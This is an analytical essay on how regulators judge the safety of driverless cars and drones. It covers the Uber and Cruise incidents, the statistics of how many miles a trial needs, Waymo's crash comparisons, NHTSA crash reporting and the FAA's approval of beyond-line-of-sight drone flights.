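A monitor can also fail. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a wide road. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

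The person behind the wheel was there to catch this sort of mistake, but she was looking at her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency, which is predictable when someone spends hours watching a machine that nearly always works. The board also criticized Arizona's weak oversight.

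Uber stopped its tests in every city immediately after the crash. Eight days later, Governor Doug Ducey suspended its testing in Arizona. Ducey had courted the company and had loosened the state's rules for driverless cars only weeks earlier, so a general distrust of the technology can't explain his decision. He also didn't suspend testing by Uber's competitors. Waymo kept driving in the Phoenix suburbs and launched a paid ride service there that December, the same month Uber resumed road tests in Pittsburgh.

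Boston officials reacted more broadly, asking the two companies testing there, nuTonomy and Optimus Ride, to pause, although neither was involved in the crash. Both soon resumed testing. The restrictions were surprisingly narrow and short for a technology that had just killed a pedestrian for the first time. Uber suffered most, and it sold its self-driving division in 2020.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

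Cruise, a driverless-car company owned mostly by General Motors, lost its California permits in 2023 after a crash that another driver started. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

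Cruise staff met the Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department said they showed it footage that ended with the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging only later, from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that the company hired to investigate concluded that employees had meant to show the whole video, but that a bad internet connection had disrupted some of the showings to officials. The employees knew about the dragging but didn't mention it, choosing to rely on the video instead. The firm found poor judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but no deliberate plan to deceive them.

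On October 24, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

The timing doesn't show whether Cruise lost its permits because of the accident or because of the concealment. The department learned that the car had dragged a woman along the street at the same time as it learned that Cruise hadn't told it so. The dragging was alarming in itself, since it showed that the software could make an injury much worse after the car had stopped.

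That August, a Cruise car had collided with a fire truck in San Francisco, injuring its passenger. During its investigation, the same department asked Cruise to halve its fleet but let the rest keep running. In 2026, after Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly entered construction zones, the department barred them from freeways but not from city streets. Of the three cases, only the one involving concealment led the department to stop driverless operation completely. That case also involved the worst injuries, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it seems likely that Cruise could have kept some of its permits if someone had described the dragging on October 3.

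An accident alone can be enough to halt a trial, as it was for Uber in Arizona, where no accusation of hiding footage was needed. Concealment does a different kind of damage, because a regulator relies on the company for most of what it knows about the cars. Once the company has left out something important, the regulator has reason to doubt its past and future crash reports. A larger trial wouldn't remove that doubt, because the additional data would come from the same company.

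In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the federal highway safety regulator $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and later admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

### Why a crash frightens officials more than a delay

Suppose ride-hailing cars with human drivers would seriously injure ten people in a city next year, and driverless cars doing the same work would injure four. Approving the driverless cars would prevent six injuries. But the four people injured would have names, families and lawyers, and reporters would ask which official signed the permit. If the official refused the permit, ten people would be hurt in ordinary crashes that nobody would connect with the decision, and nobody would know which of them approval would have saved.

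An official who cared only about injuries would approve the cars. One who cared mainly about blame would refuse, even while believing every number.

Drug regulators have long known that they face more criticism for approving drugs than for failing to approve them. In 1974, Alexander Schmidt, then head of the Food and Drug Administration, complained that he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while the hearings criticizing it for approving one were too numerous to count.

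The comparison with injuries depends on how accurate the estimates are. Before a first trial, nobody knows whether the driverless cars would injure four people or forty, so an official who refuses may simply be cautious. The incentive matters most once the evidence is fairly good, because it gives the official a reason to keep asking for more.

Officials also face pressure to allow trials. Governors like to announce new industries, as Ducey did, and companies complain loudly about delay. Sometimes people hurt by a delay testify in person. At the Minneapolis hearing, Justin Salisbury, who is blind, told the council that drivers sometimes suddenly cancel his rides, and he wondered whether his disability was the reason. He said he might choose a driverless car if he could. The harm of delay is much easier to see in someone who can't get to work than in a crash that driverless cars might have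 prevented. His testimony may have been more likely to correct the imbalance than another table of injury rates, but the council still passed the ordinance.

### Why distrust stops some trials and not others

Distrust alone does not appear to restrict trials of driverless cars in the United States. Waymo's fleet grew from 700 vehicles in early 2025 to about 4,000 across 15 cities in September 2026, according to Rogelberg. Throughout that period, most Americans were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car.

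Whether distrust stops a trial seems to depend more on who has the power to block it than on how many people oppose it. In 2017 Texas barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles, so Austin's council could not have passed the same ordinance as Minneapolis's even if it had felt the same way. San Francisco's officials objected strongly when Waymo and Cruise applied to run paid driverless taxis around the clock in 2023, and the city's fire department had recorded many cases of the cars interfering with emergencies. California's Public Utilities Commission approved the expansion anyway, by three votes to one. The crash that ended Cruise's service came less than two months later, which suggests that the city's distrust had some basis.

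Britain suggests that public opinion does not always decide whether trials go ahead. It was the most wary of the eight countries that YouGov surveyed, yet Parliament passed a law in 2024 to allow self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025 the government brought forward small commercial pilots without a human monitor, to start from spring 2026. However, the law requires taxi-like services to get consent from the authority that licenses taxis in the area, so Transport for London could still keep such services out of the capital.

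Organized opposition matters too, especially where the opponents are close to the decision-makers. Drivers' groups and unions were prominent in Minneapolis, San Diego, Massachusetts and New York. They have less success with governors and mayors, who answer to a wider electorate. California's legislature twice passed bills, strongly backed by the Teamsters union, that required a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. Frey's veto fits the same pattern. But New York's governor gave in to the opposition, so leaving the decision to a governor or mayor does not guarantee approval.

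Timing may be just as important. California wrote its permit system before driverless taxis competed with anyone, and by the time opposition grew, the cars had regular passengers who would miss them. In Minneapolis, the drivers organized before Waymo had carried any customers, so the council could block the service without taking away something voters already used.

These explanations are hard to separate with so few cases. States that stop their cities from regulating driverless cars also tend to have weaker unions, and Waymo presumably avoids places it expects to be hostile. Counting city bans would therefore understate how much distrust limits trials, because some trials never get as far as an application.

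Distrust also affects which evidence is missing. None of the five areas that Aguilar Prieto listed for Waymo's freeway service has winters like Minnesota's. Unions in Minnesota and elsewhere argue that the cars can't cope with severe weather. Millions more miles in Phoenix won't show whether they're right, but a winter of rider-only driving in another snowy city might, if one allows it.

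## How much evidence a trial can supply

A winter of driverless taxis in a snowy city would settle some questions about common events but provide almost no evidence about rare ones. Crashes that cause injuries are common enough that a fairly small trial could count them. Deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive for years without one, whether or not it is safer than human drivers.

### The rule of three

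Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret a record with no bad events. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the highest death rate reasonably consistent with that record is about 3/n per mile.

The 3 comes from finding the death rate at which a fleet would have only a 5% chance of driving n miles without a death. If the chance of a death in any one mile is r, the chance of getting through that mile without one is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−rn). Setting that equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives rn ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3/n. At any higher rate, the fleet would have had more than a 95% chance of at least one death.

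American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. For 3/n to equal that rate, n has to be about 275 million miles.

The rule gives an upper limit rather than an estimate. A fleet that drives 1 million miles without a death might be far safer than human drivers or more than 200 times as deadly, and nobody could tell which from the death count alone. The rule also assumes no deaths. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion. After two deaths, it needs about 578 million.

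### What Kalra and Paddock calculated

Kalra and Paddock, who worked at RAND, an American research organization, published the 275-million-mile figure in *Driving to safety* (2016). They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's driverless fleet had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles.

That was the easiest of their three questions. They also asked how far the cars would have to drive for their rate to be known to within 20%, and how far to show that they were 20% better than human drivers.

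| What the miles must show (95% confidence) | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The paper also gives a figure of 5 billion miles for showing a 20% reduction in deaths, but a test over that distance would have only an even chance of detecting the improvement. Human drivers would kill about 54 people on average over that distance and the safer cars about 43, and chance alone often moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven. Raising the chance of detection to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the cars were only 5% better.

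Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove driverless cars safe by test-driving them before release. Kalra disclosed that her spouse was an engineer on Google's driverless-car project, which stood to gain if regulators stopped expecting such proof. However, the conclusion rests on arithmetic that anyone can check.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

In June, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven more than 220 million rider-only miles by the end of March. It estimated that they had been in 47 fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 94%. That implies about 3 crashes, compared with about 50 for human drivers.

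The next update took the total to 271.3 million miles by the end of June. Waymo put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, or 55 fewer, which implies about 3 against 58. Crashes causing any injury were down 82%, or 841 fewer. (The headline of Loupia (2026), *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, turned these into 841 injuries, but one crash can injure several people.)

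Luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large. With three events, the upper limit on Waymo's rate is about 7.75/n, or 0.03 serious crashes per million miles. Even that limit is about 86% below Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, which is 0.21.

A single crash can still change a count of three substantially. On November 16, 2026, an oncoming car, apparently speeding, struck a Waymo that had stopped at an intersection in Phoenix and pushed it into a second Waymo. The driver of the oncoming car was reportedly in critical condition, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. Waymo counts each of its vehicles in a crash, regardless of fault, so this crash could raise the total from three to five, which would still be a small fraction of 58.

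There is much less evidence on deaths. At the 2013 national rate, which is only a rough guide because it includes freeways and country roads, human drivers would have had about 2.4 deaths over 220 million miles and 3.0 over 271 million. So even with no deaths, Waymo would have driven slightly too few miles to meet the rule of three, and its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo and killed someone in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then struck and killed him. Neither death suggests that Waymo's software drove badly, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include both. Waymo accepts that it lacks the miles to compare fatal crashes and doesn't publish a separate count of them.

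By June 2026 Waymo's cars were covering more than 4 million miles a week, so they will have passed Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles in July. This is consistent with the paper's conclusion that companies couldn't collect such evidence before release, because Waymo collected most of it while carrying paying passengers. A regulator who insists on road statistics about deaths before permitting deployment is asking for evidence that companies can realistically collect only through deployment.

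Even at 4 million miles a week, 11 billion miles would take about 50 years. But a larger improvement is easier to detect. If driverless cars prevented 80% of deaths instead of 20%, roughly 600 million miles would probably be enough to show they were safer than human drivers.

### What fifty cars can show

Most trials are far smaller. A one-year pilot of 50 cars with nobody at the wheel, each driving 40,000 miles, would cover 2 million miles. At Waymo's benchmark rates, human drivers would have about 0.4 serious-injury crashes and 7.5 crashes causing any injury over that distance.

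The pilot would reveal almost nothing about serious injuries. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would have a 66% chance of finishing the year without a serious crash. By the rule of three, a year without one would be consistent with a rate as high as 1.5 per million miles, seven times the human rate.

Injuries of any severity are more useful. If the cars were no safer than human drivers, they would have two or fewer injury crashes only about 2% of the time, so a regulator could treat that result as good evidence that they were safer. The safer the cars are, the more likely they are to achieve it.

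| True injury-crash rate | Average number in 2 million miles | Chance of two or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 7.5 | 2% |
| 20% lower | 6.0 | 6% |
| Half | 3.8 | 27% |
| As low as Waymo's | 1.3 | 85% |

A pilot of this size would probably show that a car as good as Waymo's is safer than human drivers. It would nearly always fail to show this for a car that was only 20% safer, even though that improvement would be worth having. It would show quickly if a car was very dangerous, since one with twice the human rate would have about 15 injury crashes in the year.

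New York's trial was much too small for either purpose. Its eight cars drove thousands of miles, but human drivers have an injury crash only about once every 150,000 miles even in San Francisco, where their rate is the highest of Waymo's five areas.

Injury crashes are an imperfect guide to serious ones. Waymo's record offers some support for using one to predict the other, since its rates of both are well below the human rates, but the two reductions differ in size. Another company's car might crash less often than human drivers but make the crashes it does have worse. Cruise's car made a crash worse in 2023 when it dragged a pedestrian after hitting her.

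### Which human drivers to compare with

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American insurers. They read the federal reports on crashes of highly automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and included only the Waymo crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer that injured or killed someone.

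The second figure is almost the same as Waymo's own 82%, but the underlying rates differ widely. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.49. Waymo's is higher partly because it adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police, and partly because it gives more weight to the busy neighborhoods where its cars drive most. However, Waymo also counts more injury crashes for its own cars (0.67 per million miles, against IIHS's 0.28), including some too minor for IIHS to expect a police report. Someone who took the human rate from one analysis and Waymo's rate from the other could get a reduction of 55% or 93%.

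A company's crash record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with the national rate of crashed vehicles rather than the rate of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a company's record with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet that is exactly as safe as the average driver look about 75% more dangerous.

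These disputes matter less for Waymo than they would for a company with a smaller advantage. Waymo's cars would be no better than human drivers only if its benchmark for injury crashes were more than five times too high. One questionable adjustment could erase a claimed improvement of 20%.

A deeper disagreement is about what to compare the cars with. An average of how people actually drive includes drunk and distracted drivers, so, as Teoh and colleagues note, it doesn't measure how well a person could drive. A car could beat that average and still fall short of the careful and competent driver in Britain's 2024 law. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody has good figures for how far they drive.

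Some of Waymo's advantage also comes from driving empty cars, which have no occupants to injure. Of the 64 driverless Waymos in IIHS's comparison, 31 had nobody in them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the company's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also down 82%. This is a good answer, though it doesn't rule out a small effect from empty cars.

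Waymo's researchers wrote the main papers behind its safety figures. The papers went through peer review, and anyone can download the data. Outsiders can check Waymo's crashes against federal records, but the mileage figures come from Waymo, and IIHS had to rely on them too. The IIHS study is therefore an independent check on how Waymo classifies crashes and chooses benchmarks, but not on how far its cars have driven.

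### New roads, new software and new cities

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so California couldn't have used it to judge whether the cars were safe on freeways, where the state stopped them in November 2026. Waymo also acknowledges that the cities in its data get little or no snow, and that it can't yet adjust for the time of day.

Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may spend more time on slow roads, where crashes do less harm. Nobody had mileage broken down by speed limit, so the researchers couldn't check.

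Software updates cause a different problem. Kalra and Paddock warned that developers would change their cars during a long test, so the early miles might not represent the car at the end. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions because separating them by version would leave too few for some comparisons.

A large fleet can avoid much of this problem. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's usual rate implies fewer than three injury crashes a week, while cars only as safe as human drivers would have about 15. If an update made the cars that much worse, Waymo should notice within a week or two. With 50 cars, it could take months. But crash counts won't reveal a fault that hasn't hurt anyone yet, like the one that sent cars into a closed construction zone.

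Moving to a new city is partly a test of whether evidence from earlier cities still applies. Across Waymo's five areas, its injury-crash rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. The cars have performed similarly in places where people drive very differently. This is encouraging for another warm city but weaker evidence about Minneapolis in January.

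Atlanta shows how quickly local evidence can build up. After 5.4 million miles there, Waymo had a statistically significant reduction in injury crashes. It had also had no serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1.2, but cars no safer than people would have had none about 30% of the time. In IIHS's data, Austin was the only city where Waymo did worse than human drivers, by 3%, but it had crashed only twice there.

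A city can therefore use a small pilot to test whether the pilot's injury rate is closer to Waymo's rate elsewhere or to that of local drivers. This is easier than establishing whether driverless cars are safe, and 2 million miles is often enough to do it. A company without a record elsewhere can't make this comparison, and Teoh and colleagues caution that Waymo's results may not apply to other companies at all.

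### The federal crash-reporting order

Most of what outsiders know about driverless-car crashes comes from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has required since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the companies it lists to report certain crashes on public roads if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the software handed control to a person just before the crash.

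Companies have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to the hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, if an airbag goes off, or if a vehicle needs towing. They report less serious crashes monthly, generally when the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The maximum penalty for a related series of violations is about $139 million. The order lasts three years from April 2025, so it will lapse in 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

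NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* is meant to find defects. On its page about the order, NHTSA explains that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, and researchers need the mileage to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported to the police, but without the mileage they couldn't calculate whether the rate was high.

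Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three pieces of information confidential: which version of the automation the car had, whether it was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The first two would help outsiders work out whether a software update or a new kind of road was to blame. NHTSA also removes some personal information. For example, the day and street names are blank in the account of a September 2026 crash in Los Angeles reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

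The reports take a lot of work to use. Companies must submit them before verifying the facts, and several reports can describe the same crash. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records, which described 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these, mostly because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or there was no real crash. They judged that a person might have reported only 22% of the remaining incidents to the police.

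The 2025 amendment added the $1,000 threshold, which should reduce the number of trivial reports. The research and advocacy group Consumer Reports was pleased that the program would continue but objected that the new version dropped some required reporting and did little about underreporting. The order also requires less reporting for driver-assistance systems, because their makers don't have to report a crash that only damages property unless an airbag goes off. If federal regulators class Tesla's Cybercabs in New York as driver assistance, as the city does, the public may hear less about their minor crashes than about Waymo's.

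Many failures don't involve a crash. The order doesn't require a company to file a report when its car blocks a fire engine or enters a closed construction zone without hitting anything.

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion" (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). His researchers want companies to report their miles by month and location, and whether anyone was supervising the car. This would reveal more about several companies than another small trial would, without putting more cars on the road.

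### What can stand in for miles on the road

Simulation is the main way to learn about fatal crashes without waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

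The second result is more informative. The first is unsurprising, since software that never drinks or speeds won't start a crash that a driver caused by drinking or speeding. Neither result covers crashes that no human driver would cause. Simulated pedestrians also do only what a programmer's model allows, and the simulation may leave out the glare or dirt that confuses real sensors. Engineers therefore need to compare the simulator's predictions with what cars do on real streets, including when nothing goes wrong.

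On a closed track, the car and its sensors are real, and engineers can pull a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked van a hundred times. The rule of three applies here too. If the car stops in time on all 100 runs, the failure rate for that exact test is probably below 3%.

The weakness is that somebody has to think of each test. For example, tests held only at crosswalks might never have revealed that Uber's software didn't account for people crossing anywhere else. Real streets produce situations that nobody would have thought to test, and a trial there helps show how many the tests have missed.

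Near-misses are more common than crashes, so a small fleet can record many of them. Engineers might count hard braking, or moments when two vehicles would have collided within a second or two if neither had changed course. If near-misses reliably predict crashes, a pilot too small to measure injuries could still give an early warning.

Near-misses may not predict crashes in the same way for software as they do for people. If a car reacts faster than a person does, it can safely leave itself less time. A car that fails to see a pedestrian may not brake at all, so its log would show no hard braking before the crash. To check how well near-misses predict crashes, researchers need a fleet that has had enough of both, and the result for one company's cars may not hold for another's.

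Software can also run silently in a car that a person is driving. It receives the same sensor data as it would in a driverless car and computes what the car should do, but it can't steer or brake. Engineers then review the moments when its output differed from what the driver did. A company could collect a whole Minneapolis winter of data this way, and people who distrust the software would have much less reason to object, which makes this one of the better ways around the circular problem.

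But silent running can't show what would have happened if the software had been driving. If the software would have braked and the driver didn't, the car behind never had to react, and the software never had to deal with the results of its decision. Silent running is good for finding objects that the software fails to recognize, but much worse for showing whether the software can merge into a line of impatient drivers.

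A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company lists the hazards, says how much risk it will accept from each, and gives evidence that the system meets those limits. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready to drive without a human driver, and afterward checks that decision against its crash statistics.

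This is more useful than a mileage total alone, because a regulator can see which claims depend on simulation and which on experience. But it can look more complete than it is, because the company usually writes the argument and will leave out any hazard it didn't think of. Waymo presumably used a process like this to judge its cars ready for freeways before three of them drove into a construction closure.

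Even a pilot too small to measure serious injuries can test a company's safety case. Before the cars start, the regulator could ask the company to predict the number of injury crashes and blocked streets. If the company predicts one injury crash in 2 million miles and the cars have six, something in the safety case is probably wrong, and the regulator can ask the company to find the error before allowing more cars.

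## Drones: approval one waiver at a time

A city that runs a small driverless-taxi pilot can compare the results with Waymo's record elsewhere. Such comparisons are harder for drones in the United States because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves long flights one operator at a time, and each operator has its own equipment, routes and conditions. The agency started work on a general rule in 2021 and had not issued it by early December 2026.

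### Why most drones stay in sight

Pilots of small planes avoid collisions partly by looking out of the window. A drone has no pilot aboard, so the FAA's rules for small drones, known as Part 107, require the operator on the ground to keep the drone in view, watch for other aircraft and give way to all of them. Flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the operator can no longer see the drone, requires special permission.

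Drones share the air below 500 feet with crop dusters, helicopters, gliders and small planes. In busy airspace, most crewed aircraft must carry a transmitter called ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their GPS position at least once a second. A drone with a receiver can pick up the signal from a few miles away. Outside busy airspace, many low-flying aircraft don't broadcast, and gliders and balloons often have no electrical system to power a transmitter.

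An operator who wants to fly BVLOS can ask the FAA to waive the rule, and the application has to explain how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft when nobody is watching it. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers by December 2025, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Most relied on receiving the ADS-B signals that some aircraft broadcast. The FAA has also accepted cameras, microphones and ground radar, which can detect aircraft that don't broadcast. But cameras can mistake birds for aircraft, microphones pick up wind and highway traffic, and radar is hard to move.

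The FAA may take up to ninety days to process a waiver application once the paperwork is complete, and applicants get little guidance on how to complete it, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *FAA UAS and AAM Integration* (2025), a review that Congress ordered.

### A waiver for two routes in North Carolina

In May 2020, the FAA gave Novant Health, a hospital network in North Carolina, a waiver to deliver protective equipment by drone during the Covid pandemic. Zipline, an American company that had been delivering blood in Rwanda since 2016, flew the drones from a depot in Kannapolis to a medical center in Huntersville.

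Zipline's drone, a small fixed-wing plane, could have hit another aircraft or fallen on someone. To reduce the danger of a fall, it had backups for its critical parts and a parachute that could lower the whole aircraft. The FAA limited the flights to two routes, with round trips of 20 to 30 miles. The routes passed through airspace around an airport, where tower controllers manage the other traffic. The waiver was due to end on October 31, 2020, or earlier if the state lifted its Covid restrictions.

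Operators also have to send data to the FAA. A monthly flight report is a standard condition of its approvals, according to an agency filing on its data collection. Companies in the agency's main trial program must also report flights on which something unexpected happened.

A few months of such reports could show how often Zipline's drone broke down on those two routes, but they would show very little about a police drone that takes off from a roof in Arizona and uses a camera to look for helicopters. This is the main weakness of approving drones by waiver. The FAA can sensibly fit the conditions to the risks of one operation, but the closer the fit, the less the results show about any other operation.

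Suppose 100 operators each make 1,000 flights without a collision. By the rule of three, each operator's record is consistent with a collision rate as high as one in 333 flights. If the FAA could treat all 100,000 flights as one trial, that upper limit would fall to about one in 33,000. But it can combine the flights only if the drones, places and safeguards are similar enough and the operators recorded their flights the same way.

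### What the FAA did with its trial data

The FAA has tried to collect evidence more systematically than this. After Congress told it in 2012 to bring drones into the national airspace, it set up test sites where companies could try more difficult flights. GAO (2020) found that the agency regularly collected data from the sites but could have used it more. According to General Aviation News (2020), the FAA had no plan for analyzing the data, and officials said only that they were considering one. GAO has since marked its recommendation as implemented.

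The next effort, the Integration Pilot Program, ran from 2017 to 2020 and paired companies with state, local and tribal governments. The Department of Transportation's inspector general audited the program and found that it had made progress, but less than industry and the participants had expected. Its successor, BEYOND, began in October 2020 and aimed to replace waivers with established rules.

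BEYOND's first phase recorded 70,563 flights, 48,383 of them BVLOS, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*, which describes a June 2025 audit. But nearly all of the BVLOS flights had a visual observer, a person on the ground who watches the sky for other aircraft. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) reports from the same audit that fewer than 763 of the more than 44,000 BVLOS flights up to that point, or about 2%, had no observer. Two participants accounted for 95% of the BVLOS flights.

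Flights with observers show whether the motors, batteries and radio links work over long distances, but not whether the drone could have avoided a helicopter by itself. A human monitor in a driverless car creates the same problem. Companies also need to fly without observers to make money, since a delivery service that posts people along every route has little advantage over a van.

Even the figure of 763 is uncertain. FAA data listed observers on one operator's BVLOS flights, but the operator told the auditors there were none. The auditors also found that the FAA had listed companies under the wrong programs. A mistake about observers matters more than most, because what a flight can be evidence of depends on whether it had one.

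Sources disagree on whether the FAA used the data. The inspector general concluded that the agency was "not using comprehensive data to inform rulemaking". The Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Major Expansion of FAA BEYOND* (2026) says that BEYOND's safety data informed the coming rule. That is a press release for the program's second phase, but the National Academy of Public Administration also found that the FAA's research partnerships had informed its rulemaking. The academy was more critical of how the agency handled waivers, finding that it considered the data in applications, but "not in a structured, intentional way". It also found that the FAA's agreements with research partners did little to make them share data with each other.

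These findings are compatible if the FAA learned a lot about some subjects and little about others. Its best example of learning is a trial around Dallas, where several companies deliver packages in the same airspace and use shared software to keep their drones apart. The FAA told GAO that this trial had provided data for the rule. But the software is "strictly a drone-to-drone service", according to an Experimental Aircraft Association analysis quoted in General Aviation News (2025), so it can't prevent a collision with a crop duster that isn't connected to it.

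### The wait for Part 108

The general rule, known as Part 108, would let companies fly BVLOS under standard conditions instead of applying for waivers. An FAA committee delivered its recommendations in March 2022, and Congress later set a deadline of September 2024 for the proposal. Robbins (2025), testifying to Congress for the drone industry, complained that there was still no draft 39 months after the recommendations. The FAA published the proposal on August 7, 2025.

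A June 2025 executive order called for a final rule within 240 days, or by early February 2026. In late January, the FAA instead reopened public comments for two weeks. It sent the final version to the White House for review on July 10, 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under review on December 3, four days before the legal deadline of December 7, which falls sixteen months after the proposal. Until the FAA issues the rule, operators need waivers or exemptions.

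Some arguments that could slow the rule are about where drones are made and which companies benefit, rather than missing evidence about crashes, so more trial flights wouldn't settle them. The proposal would accept only drones made in the United States or in countries with a suitable agreement, and no such agreement for drones existed when DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, summarized the comments. Manufacturers and public safety agencies warned that this would exclude most drones now in use. FedScoop's *Beyond visual line-of-sight* reports that a senior transportation official resisted calls for speed because a rushed rule could favor established companies or lock in their technology.

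### Which aircraft should give way

The most contentious part of the proposal would change who gives way to whom. Small drones currently have to yield to every other aircraft. Under Part 108, a drone would have the right of way over a crewed aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position. The proposal would make exceptions around busy airports, over the most densely populated areas, and for aircraft taking off or landing at any airport or heliport. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed the right of way, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the notice that reopened comments in January.

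Drone companies argue that ADS-B is the most effective way for a drone to detect other aircraft, so other aircraft should use it. Extra sensors make a drone heavier, so it does more damage if it hits something. The industry's trade association, AUVSI, welcomed the change in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*. Transmitters on more aircraft would also help crewed pilots see each other. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, the FAA considered requiring transmitters for all crewed flights below 500 feet but decided that this would cost pilots too much. The FAA proposed allowing a cheap portable device instead.

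Crewed aviation's main reply is that pilots can't give way to drones they can't see. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) warned that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Long-standing FAA guidance allows a pilot 12.5 seconds to spot an aircraft, recognize the danger and get out of the way. A crop duster flying at 140 miles per hour covers almost half a mile in that time, and a drone a few feet wide is hard to pick out at half that distance. The pilot couldn't find it on a screen either, because the proposal would stop drones from broadcasting on ADS-B, where the FAA fears that huge numbers of them would overload the frequency.

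Ten groups, including balloonists, parachutists and aerial firefighters, signed AOPA (2025), a joint statement of these concerns. A balloonist who did see a drone could do little to avoid it, because a balloon can't steer around things.

The pilots have the better argument about safety, because a duty to give way prevents collisions only if the person who has it can carry it out. The FAA seems to have recognized this, since it told GAO that the committee's similar recommendation did not account for low-flying aircraft without transmitters or for police flights that turn theirs off. The proposal's exceptions cover some of these cases, but a crop duster over a field would still have to give way.

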